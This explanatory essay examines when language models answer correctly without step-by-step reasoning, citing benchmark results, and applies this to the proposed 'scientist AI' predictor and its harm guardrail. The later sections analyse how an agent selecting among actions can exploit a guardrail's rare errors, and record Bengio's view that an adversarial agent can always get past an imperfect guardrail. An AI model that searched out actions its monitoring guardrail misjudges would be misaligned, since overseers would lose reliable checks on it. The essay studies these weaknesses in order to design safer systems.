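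The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. Step-by-step reasoning raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, but helped little or not at all on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95 percent of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

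Outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, 59 of 182 comparisons still showed a statistically significant gain from step-by-step reasoning. Of these, 26 were on MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, where the benefit was mainly on mathematical questions. About half of the rest were on two datasets designed to need several steps of reasoning.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from calculation by having a model first turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. Answering immediately from the plan gave only a small part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. Working through the plan step by step helped much more, and running it with ordinary software usually helped most. So step-by-step reasoning helped the models mainly with carrying out the calculations rather than planning them.

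### Newer models

Sprague and colleagues tested reasoning that a prompt asked for. Many newer models, including Qwen3.5-27B, have a built-in reasoning mode, which could extend the benefit to more kinds of question. These are some of Ding and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5-27B:

| Task | Correct immediately | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying what a user wants (CLINC150) | 95.5% | 97.5% |
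| Identifying what a bank customer wants | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| Choosing the best of four chess moves | 40.4% | 45.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 60.7% | 85.5% |
| Comparing dates | 35.5% | 99.0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 37.5% | 100.0% |

Dates and arithmetic fit the earlier pattern. The gain on science questions is also large, but many of those questions involve calculations, so the gain doesn't show that reasoning now helps with pure recall.

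Across 2,626 routine questions, reasoning corrected 183 wrong answers but made 99 correct ones wrong, which cancelled about half of the benefit. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) reports a similar contrast within text classification. Reasoning improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but it lowered scores in 36 to 57 percent of comparisons on simpler sentiment tasks. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark with 72 domains, mostly factual or otherwise straightforward, where reasoning brings little or no benefit.

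Even tasks with definite rules don't always need written steps. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Gemma4-31B did equally well with and without reasoning on four tasks that involve manipulating characters, because it was already close to perfect without reasoning. On one of the tests, checking for palindromes, reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse.

### How much fits into one pass

Yang and colleagues measured question difficulty by counting the tokens Qwen3.8-27B typically wrote before reaching the right answer. Jev's one-pass accuracy was 99 percent on questions that took Qwen fewer than 250 tokens and 50 percent on those that took it more than 4,000.

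Jev was also tested on long logs of people joining and leaving projects. It could always find what happened to a given person on a given day, even in a log of 20,000 tokens. When asked which projects the person belonged to after 16 changes, its accuracy fell to between 53 and 80 percent, depending on the length of the log. The main difficulty was combining many entries while ignoring similar ones, rather than the number of changes. Jev answered perfectly when the log contained only that person's entries, and almost perfectly when essay text replaced everyone else's.

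Some limits apply however a model is trained. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) defined a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any calculation with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable size can reach. They proved that a model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling if filler text replaces its written reasoning. For some tasks, such as tracking a long series of rearrangements of five objects, the ceiling is no better than guessing. Small transformers trained to write out each step solved this task at every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Transformers trained without written steps needed more layers for longer sequences, as Hu and colleagues had also found.

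Nobody knows how well language models could answer ordinary mathematics problems without step-by-step reasoning. On two collections of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of open models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Some of this loss may come from the models' training, which gives them little practice at answering without reasoning. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the reasoning did.

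A model can also fail at tasks that it could in principle do in a single pass. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of GPT-5.2 on three problems, including deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list. A transformer can do this in a single pass, but with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance. With even the lowest level of reasoning, it was nearly perfect.

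Accuracy without reasoning improves with model size. The Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters answered 51, 54 and 62 percent of Ding and colleagues' questions correctly without reasoning. But Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size as the largest of these, answered 60 percent correctly. It improved by reasoning more briefly, using an average of 722 tokens per question instead of 1,856 to reach about the same final accuracy.

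Combining even two facts in one pass seems to take a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on people's birth years. Every model was at least 99 percent accurate when finding the answer took one step. When it took two steps, through another person, most models did little better than guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Frontier models are much larger, so these results are weak evidence of how many steps they can combine.

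### Letting the model choose when to reason

If a model could tell which questions need reasoning, it could answer the rest immediately. Ding and colleagues tried accepting the model's immediate answer when its confidence was above a threshold and having it reason otherwise. With the threshold set to keep accuracy within about one percentage point of always reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answered 38 percent of questions immediately. On a separate set of 231 mostly short business decisions, it answered 71 percent immediately and was 97.0 percent accurate overall, compared with 97.8 percent when it always reasoned.

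The rule used reasoning on 62 percent of the main test, while a perfect selector would have used it on only 24 percent. The rule used it too often because low confidence is a sign that an immediate answer is likely to be wrong, not that reasoning would correct it. On the chess puzzles, for example, the rule used reasoning 98 percent of the time and gained only about five points. For three of the four models tested, asking the model whether it could decide "at a glance" was a better way to choose when to use reasoning than measuring its confidence in the answer. No method that Ding and colleagues tested on Qwen3.5-27B achieved even half of a perfect selector's advantage over choosing at random.

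The share of questions that can safely go without reasoning also depends on how many errors are acceptable. Ding and colleagues used a statistical test to choose confidence thresholds that should keep errors among the immediate answers below a given limit:

| Error limit | Answered immediately | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.3% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 24.5% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 0.0% | – |

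The last row partly reflects the amount of data. Even with no errors, the test needs about 300 independent groups of questions to confirm an error rate below 1 percent.

Other developers train models to choose when to reason step by step. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a model that skipped its reasoning stage on up to 77.6 percent of MATH-500 problems. A model can skip that stage and still write a worked solution as part of its answer, so 77.6 percent is probably not the share it solved in one pass. This would explain the apparent conflict with the large losses that He and colleagues found on the same collection.

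These shares depend on the system as well as the questions. In *AdaThinking-E* (2026), two models were about equally accurate on questions about charts, but one used reasoning on 27 percent of them and the other on 82 percent.

### Probabilities with and without reasoning

Ding and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, as well as whether its answer was right. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Qwen3.5-27B, the average difference was 0.027 when it answered immediately and between 0.017 and 0.036 when it reasoned first, at every length of reasoning they checked.

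The immediate answers were about as well calibrated as the reasoned ones, even though their accuracy was 20 points lower. An answer can be well calibrated without using all the evidence, as with the clinic software that ignored its test. An immediate answer to an arithmetic problem may be a calibrated guess even though the question contains everything needed to be certain.

This calibration required dividing the model's log odds by a number fitted to labelled questions. The number was 1.61 with no reasoning and 4.07 after full reasoning. On a question with two options, an uncorrected probability of 99 percent would become about 95 percent with no reasoning and 76 percent after full reasoning. The longer the model reasoned, the more its uncorrected probabilities overstated its accuracy. Ding and colleagues warn that the correction may not carry over to other kinds of question.

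Immediate answers also depended on the order of the options, which shouldn't affect a posterior. For 37.5 percent of questions, at least one reordering changed the model's preferred immediate answer. Averaging the probabilities over several orders raised accuracy from 62.2 to 64.2 percent.

Calibration can fail when part of the evidence is wrong. Yang and colleagues added a one-line summary to some of their project logs. When the summary was outdated and the log contradicted it, Jev still gave the summary's wrong answer in 61 to 100 percent of cases where that answer was available. For Jev's ordinary mistakes on the logs, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83 percent of the time. With an outdated summary, this fell to 53 percent, barely better than chance. In logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B recognised 74 percent of outdated summaries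 in one pass and 95 percent after reasoning.

### When more reasoning doesn't help

Some questions are easy for people but hard for models, with or without reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 of them, in 136 groups of four closely related versions. The tasks include counting objects in a picture, following an arrow and editing a string of letters. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks.

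The best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, the share of groups in which a model is right on all four versions, four times each. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the effect of more reasoning on this score depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 55.1% | 97.5% |
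| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Even at high effort, the model fell short on about 30 percent of the groups, so the small gain from reasoning doesn't show that quick answers to vision questions are good enough. Across the 18 models in the main comparison, visual perception errors accounted for about 73 percent of wrong answers. Reasoning can't easily recover a detail that the model misread in the image, just as it can't supply a rare fact that the model never learned.

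Gemini 4 Argon, a leading model, answered 88.7 percent of the questions correctly on a single try at low effort, with no reported reasoning tokens, and 94.1 percent at high effort. The low-effort answers may still have included some working in their visible text.

### Changing familiar problems

A correct immediate answer might come from a general procedure or from memory of a similar problem. Testing a model on new problems can help tell which. Ding and colleagues generated puzzles by computer, so the models could not have seen the exact questions in training. Qwen3.5-27B answered about 54 percent correctly without reasoning and more than 99 percent with it, and the results were almost the same in English and Chinese. The model had evidently learned procedures that work on new problems, but it usually had to write out the steps to use them.

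Another way is to change a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that in about 8 percent of wrong answers, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing what had changed. These make up less than 1 percent of all the answers collected, and some came after extensive reasoning. The figures are approximate because a language model assigned the causes.

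Smaller changes to a question could also affect whether models answered it correctly. Each group in Humanity's First Exam has an original question and three variants with different names, wording or layout. The leading models did about equally well on originals and variants, but a model that failed one version was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers.

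## How many of a scientist AI's questions would be easy in these ways?

Researchers chose the questions in these tests, but a scientist AI's questions would come from its users and its own safety checks. The share that is easy therefore depends on what people ask and how the system works.

### Statements that are true or false

In the design Bengio and colleagues propose, every unknown is a statement that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is neither, so the system would instead record that a particular person said it.

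Most of the training text would get the same treatment. An article claiming that a drug works would be recorded as its author's claim, with the source and date. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements count as facts. Whether the drug works is an unknown, so the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of an internet flooded with text claiming that the Earth is flat. The predictor would learn more about the people who write such things, but it would not necessarily assign a higher probability to a flat Earth.

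### Direct answers and the Explainer

Bengio and colleagues call a direct, one-pass answer "system 1". For a "system 2" answer, another trained model, the Explainer, generates a few statements relevant to the query. The predictor samples truth values for these statements using the probabilities it assigns them, answers the query given each sample, and averages the results.

Suppose the query is whether an antibiotic will help a patient with a chest infection. The Explainer might suggest the statement "the infection is bacterial". If the predictor gives this a probability of 30 percent, and gives the antibiotic an 80 percent chance of helping if it is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false, the answer is

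$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.31$$

The predictor could add up both cases exactly if there were only one statement, but many statements would create too many cases to add up, so it would have to sample. In this example, an average over 10 samples would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, and an average over 100 samples by about 3.

The averaged answer is better than the direct one only if the suggested statements are relevant and the predictor judges them more accurately than it judges the original query. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that a proof sketch can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a network's direct guess. They also argue that errors are harder to hide in a system 2 answer, because training penalises inconsistent probabilities.

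### What the accuracy assumption covers

Bengio and colleagues don't prove that the predictor becomes accurate in use. They assume it. Let $Q_t(y \mid x)$ be the predicted probability of $y$ given $x$ after $t$ steps of training, $P_n(y \mid x)$ the posterior given $n$ training examples, and $\lambda_n$ the query distribution in deployment. Their Assumption 4.13 is that there are tolerances $\delta_t$, shrinking to zero, for which

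$$\lambda_n\big(\{(x,y) : |Q_t(y \mid x) - P_n(y \mid x)| > \delta_t\}\big) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The share of queries with an error above the tolerance $\delta_t$ goes to zero, even though $\delta_t$ also goes to zero. No error can be larger than 1, so the average error is at most $\delta_t$ plus that share, which means the average goes to zero too. The assumption doesn't specify how much training a given level of accuracy would take.

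It also leaves open what share of queries a single pass can handle. $Q$ stands for the full predictor, including the Explainer. The assumption could hold even if most direct answers were poor, as long as the system used the Explainer for those queries and this made the answers accurate.

The assumption implies a property that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic caution. For a small number $\rho$, the predictor fails on a query if it gives a probability above $1 - \rho/2$ when the posterior is below $1 - \rho$, or a probability below $\rho/2$ when the posterior is above $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, an answer of 97 percent is a failure if the posterior is 85 percent. An answer of 80 percent is not a failure even if the posterior is 40 percent, because only answers above 95 percent or below 5 percent count as confident. The predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every such $\rho$, the share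 of queries on which it fails goes to zero with more training. This follows from the assumption because every failure is an error of more than $\rho/2$.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, some rare queries may still get overconfident answers. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails when an experiment tests conditions nobody had tried. They expect such queries to become rarer with training, but suggest extra caution, such as wider confidence intervals, where safety is at stake.

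### Sorting the likely queries

Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how often each type of query would come up. One can still ask which of the four conditions each type is likely to meet. The table below is a reasoned judgement, not a measurement:

| Type of query | Example | Why a direct answer might be accurate | What could make it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established facts | Does water expand when it freezes? | The question recurs | The fact is obscure |
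| Base rates | Will a randomly chosen newborn be a twin? | The prior is almost the whole answer | An extra detail, such as fertility treatment, changes it |
| Forecasts | Will it rain in Montreal on January 1st, 2030? | Evidence adds little to the climate record | The event is close and recent news matters |
| Routine data analysis | Given 500 patients' results, does a drug lower blood pressure by more than 5 points on average? | The posterior is nearly Gaussian | Patients dropped out for reasons related to the drug |
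| Comparison of rival theories | Does dark matter consist of particles? | Famous disputes recur | The evidence comes from many connected sources |
| Consequences of new interventions | Will a new tax on flights reduce carbon emissions? | A few local links may account for most of the effect | Side effects spread through the economy |
| Mathematical deductions | Does a given 600-digit number have a prime factor ending in 7? | Usually no reason, unless the question recurs | The answer is certain but may take enormous computation to find |
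| Intentions of agents | Did a company delay a report to mislead investors? | Weak evidence leaves the answer near the base rate | People hide their motives and anticipate each other |
| Guardrail queries | Will running this code pose a security risk? | Most code is harmless and much of it is familiar | The rare exceptions are the ones that matter |

Facts, base rates and routine analyses look like the best candidates for direct answers, and mathematical deductions look like the worst. In principle, someone who knows the axioms has all the evidence, so the posterior is 0 or 1. But Bengio and colleagues don't assume that the predictor can recognise everything that follows from its evidence.

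Yes-or-no questions on which rival theories disagree can be easier than they look, because the answer is just a weighted average of the theories' predictions. Suppose two theories fit all past observations equally well and have equal priors. If one gives an experiment a 90 percent chance of a positive result and the other gives it 20 percent, the posterior probability of a positive result is 55 percent. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the system would average over the theories and would have no drive to run the experiment that could show which is right. This leaves the system uncertain wherever passive observation can't distinguish between two causal explanations, but that uncertainty is correct given the data. The difficult computation is finding the weights when the theories don't fit equally well, since the weights depend on how well each theory explains the whole dataset.

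Some forecasts need query-time computation because publishing them changes the outcome. Suppose that announcing a probability $q$ of a bank run makes the actual probability $0.1 + 0.7q$. The only forecast that remains correct once published is 1/3. Bengio and colleagues have separate software search for such a forecast. If the software starts at 10 percent and feeds each answer back into the predictor, it needs nine queries to get within a percentage point of 1/3. Each of the nine answers could be direct, but the search as a whole still requires computation at query time.

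Intentions are hard to infer, and answers about them are hard to evaluate. Bengio and colleagues class intentions as unobservable, so the training data contain what people said about their motives but not the motives themselves. If the predictor were systematically wrong about why companies delay reports, comparing its answers with later events might not reveal the error.

### Two safety checks for every answer

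Many of the system's queries would come from its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system queries the predictor twice, once for the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and once for the probability if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by a threshold $\alpha$ or more. If every answer goes through this check, each user question adds two guardrail queries, so guardrail queries make up at least two thirds of the total.

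Most of a scientist AI's questions would be easy and might be suitable for direct answers. For example, telling someone that water expands when it freezes has almost no effect on the probability of a catastrophe. But a predictor that always reported no increase in risk would also be right nearly every time, and it would never block anything. It would have the same fault as the software that ignored the test for a rare disease.

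Guardrail decisions can also depend on very small errors. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1 percent if the system withholds an answer and 0.3 percent if it releases it. The log odds rise by 1.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system should withhold the answer. If the predictor estimates the second probability as 0.12 percent instead, the rise is only 0.18 and the system releases the answer. This error of 0.18 percentage points would hardly affect an average. It also wouldn't count as a failure of epistemic caution with $\rho = 0.1$, because $\rho$ would have to be around 0.0025 to capture it.

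To reduce such errors, Bengio and colleagues require safety-relevant queries to get a minimum share of the training weight, however the other queries are distributed, and they let the designer choose that minimum. This should help for the same reason that training on more positive tests helps a network learn about a rare disease.

The mix of queries also depends on how people use the system. LawZero, the nonprofit developing the scientist AI, mentions two main uses in its announcement *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). As a guardrail, the system would judge another AI's actions and responses. If that AI writes software, most of these might be routine commands it has issued thousands of times. As a research tool, the system would suggest hypotheses and estimate probabilities in fields such as medicine, climate science and cybersecurity, where researchers would often ask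 new questions.

### Forecasts and physics calculations

Current AI systems already do well on some of the harder types of query, but they use a lot of computation at query time. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots and professional forecasters predict the same events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance ($p = 0.935$). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

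On average, a team of the best bots forecasts about as well as a team of professionals. Individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots, rather than just the best, trailed the professionals by about 12 points. These scores don't measure distance from the correct posterior, which nobody knows for such questions, and the bots and the professionals could share the same errors.

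The results also don't show how good the bots' immediate guesses would be. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually a frontier model inside a program that leads it through a long research process, which makes it slower and more expensive than an ordinary chatbot. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after an earlier tournament and concluded that, when everyone uses frontier models, the design of the surrounding program makes a much larger difference. *FutureEval* (Metaculus, 2026) also describes a separate leaderboard where every model gets the same fixed prompt. Comparing its scores with the bots' scores could indicate how much the surrounding programs help, but even the leaderboard scores may not reflect immediate guesses, because a model can still reason at length before answering.

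*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that have definite answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, run with web search and code execution, solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

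GPT-6 Astra had up to eight hours for most problems and wrote about 18,000 tokens per problem on average. Each token takes a pass through the model, so these answers were far from single-pass, even though the calculations needed little compute. It solved 46 problems without web search. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature, which suggests that they store the ingredients of these answers in their weights. Combining those ingredients still took code and thousands of tokens.

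A stored answer can mislead, as one problem shows. The problem is a four-dimensional version of a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. A semantic cache makes the same kind of mistake when it returns the answer to a similar but different question.

The only problem GPT-6 Astra failed when it could search the web was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve, which is an inverse problem. No other model solved it either. Inferring causes from effects is also an inverse problem, but this is a single case, and Chandra and colleagues say its solution involved some play on the wording. They also ran each system only once per problem, so the exact scores are uncertain.

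These problems also had clear answers that physicists could check. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and worked out what to calculate with it. The results are therefore weaker evidence about queries that compare theories.

### Familiar parts, unfamiliar questions

The physics results support the view that many new scientific questions are rearrangements of old ones. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" because each extends an existing result with known techniques. Bengio and colleagues build a similar idea into their design by requiring that every mechanism that affects the future also operated in the past. For example, a prediction about a new satellite uses the same law of gravity that governed old ones.

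This could greatly reduce what a network has to learn. A thousand mechanisms can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. As with the clinic's log-odds formula, a network that had learned the thousand mechanisms and how to combine them would not need to have been trained on any particular group.

But simple, familiar parts don't guarantee a simple calculation. Finding an encryption key is hard even though each step of the encryption is easy. An economy may also be hard to calculate, even if each firm follows understandable rules, because every firm's prices affect the others. Language models often need written reasoning to use a procedure they know.

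People may also consult a scientist AI mainly about questions that familiar answers don't cover. Suppose 95 percent of a clinic's cases are routine. If doctors handle nine in ten of the routine cases and send the rest to the AI, along with all the unusual ones, then 34 percent of the cases it receives are unusual. If the AI is so cheap and convenient that the doctors send it everything, only 5 percent are unusual. The same system could therefore receive very different query distributions from two clinics with identical patients.

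Acceptance rates from trained inference networks can't show which is closer to the truth, because the real datasets came from experiments that researchers had designed a model for. A scientist AI's users, however, could ask about anything they can put into words.

### When a few bad answers matter most

Even if nearly all queries are easy, the rest can account for much of the error. Suppose 97 percent of direct answers have an error of 0.01 and 3 percent have an error of 0.3. The average error is

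$$0.97 \times 0.01 + 0.03 \times 0.3 = 0.0187$$

The average error is low, at about 0.019, but nearly half of it comes from the 3 percent of queries that are hard. If a wrong answer to a hard query does ten times as much damage as a wrong answer to an easy one, the hard queries account for 90 percent of the total damage, and the average error weighted by stakes rises to about 0.08.

Higher-stakes questions probably tend to be somewhat harder. Decisions about a new drug or an unfamiliar piece of code tend to matter more than questions with well-known answers, and they have fewer precedents. But some high-stakes questions do have well-known answers, such as whether two common medicines are safe to take together.

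Choosing between options gives hard queries even more weight. Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 actions and asks the predictor how likely each is to succeed. Each actually has a 50 percent chance. The predictor's estimate is off by 0.01 for 97 of the actions and by 0.3 for the other three, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

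There is a 7 in 8 chance that the predictor overestimates at least one of the three hard cases. When that happens, the agent picks an action with an estimated 80 percent chance of success and a true chance of 50 percent. The error in the chosen estimate averages 0.26, about 14 times the average over all proposals. This can happen even if the agent isn't malicious and doesn't know where the predictor is weak. The same thing would happen if the agent looked for the action with the lowest estimated probability of harm.

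### From predictions to actions

Selection of this kind matters because people could easily turn a predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. Responding to this criticism in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, agreed that this is possible and said that LawZero intends to build such an agent itself, with the same kind of safety guarantees as the predictor.

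Bengio also accepted that a separately trained agent could learn to find actions that a guardrail misjudges, because neural networks always make some mistakes. Bengio said that in a fully adversarial contest there will always be a way past an imperfect guardrail. LawZero proposes using one network as both agent and guardrail, and training it not to optimise its actions where its harm estimates are uncertain. The system would also estimate how reliable each answer is and reject queries whose answers are unreliable.

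Rejecting unreliable answers would help, but the system would have to reject nearly all of them for this to work well. Suppose it rejects two of the three hard cases in the example with 100 actions. The predictor still has an even chance of overestimating the third, and the average error in the chosen estimate falls only from 0.26 to about 0.16. The trust estimate is also a learned answer, so it may be least accurate on unfamiliar queries.

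Bengio and colleagues make a safety argument that can hold even if some answers are wrong. It covers only harms that would take many coordinated errors, or very large ones, and excludes uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation. In one example, a chatbot could seriously harm its users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 people. If 1 percent of possible predictors make any particular one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

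They present this as an illustration and say that their theorem doesn't assume independence. An amortized predictor's errors may be far from independent, because one function produces all its answers. If the 10,000 messages are so similar that a predictor that misjudges one misjudges them all, the fraction is 1 percent. The true figure would depend on how much the messages have in common. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should still be very small for realistic harms, since training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, but they have not yet established this for specific scenarios.

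Another objection is that a system limited to prediction will fall behind ones that run experiments and look things up. Bengio and colleagues reply that separate, auditable software can search and pass the results to the predictor as evidence. This would make the posterior more informative but each query more specific. Even if a question about a drug is common, the same question with this morning's search results attached is probably new.

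The system's last resort is to give no answer, which is safe only if doing nothing is safe. One of Fornasiere and colleagues' example queries is whether steering left will stop a car from hitting a child, and the car must take some course even if it gets no answer. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis when withholding an answer is risky, and that an agent would need a cautious default action.
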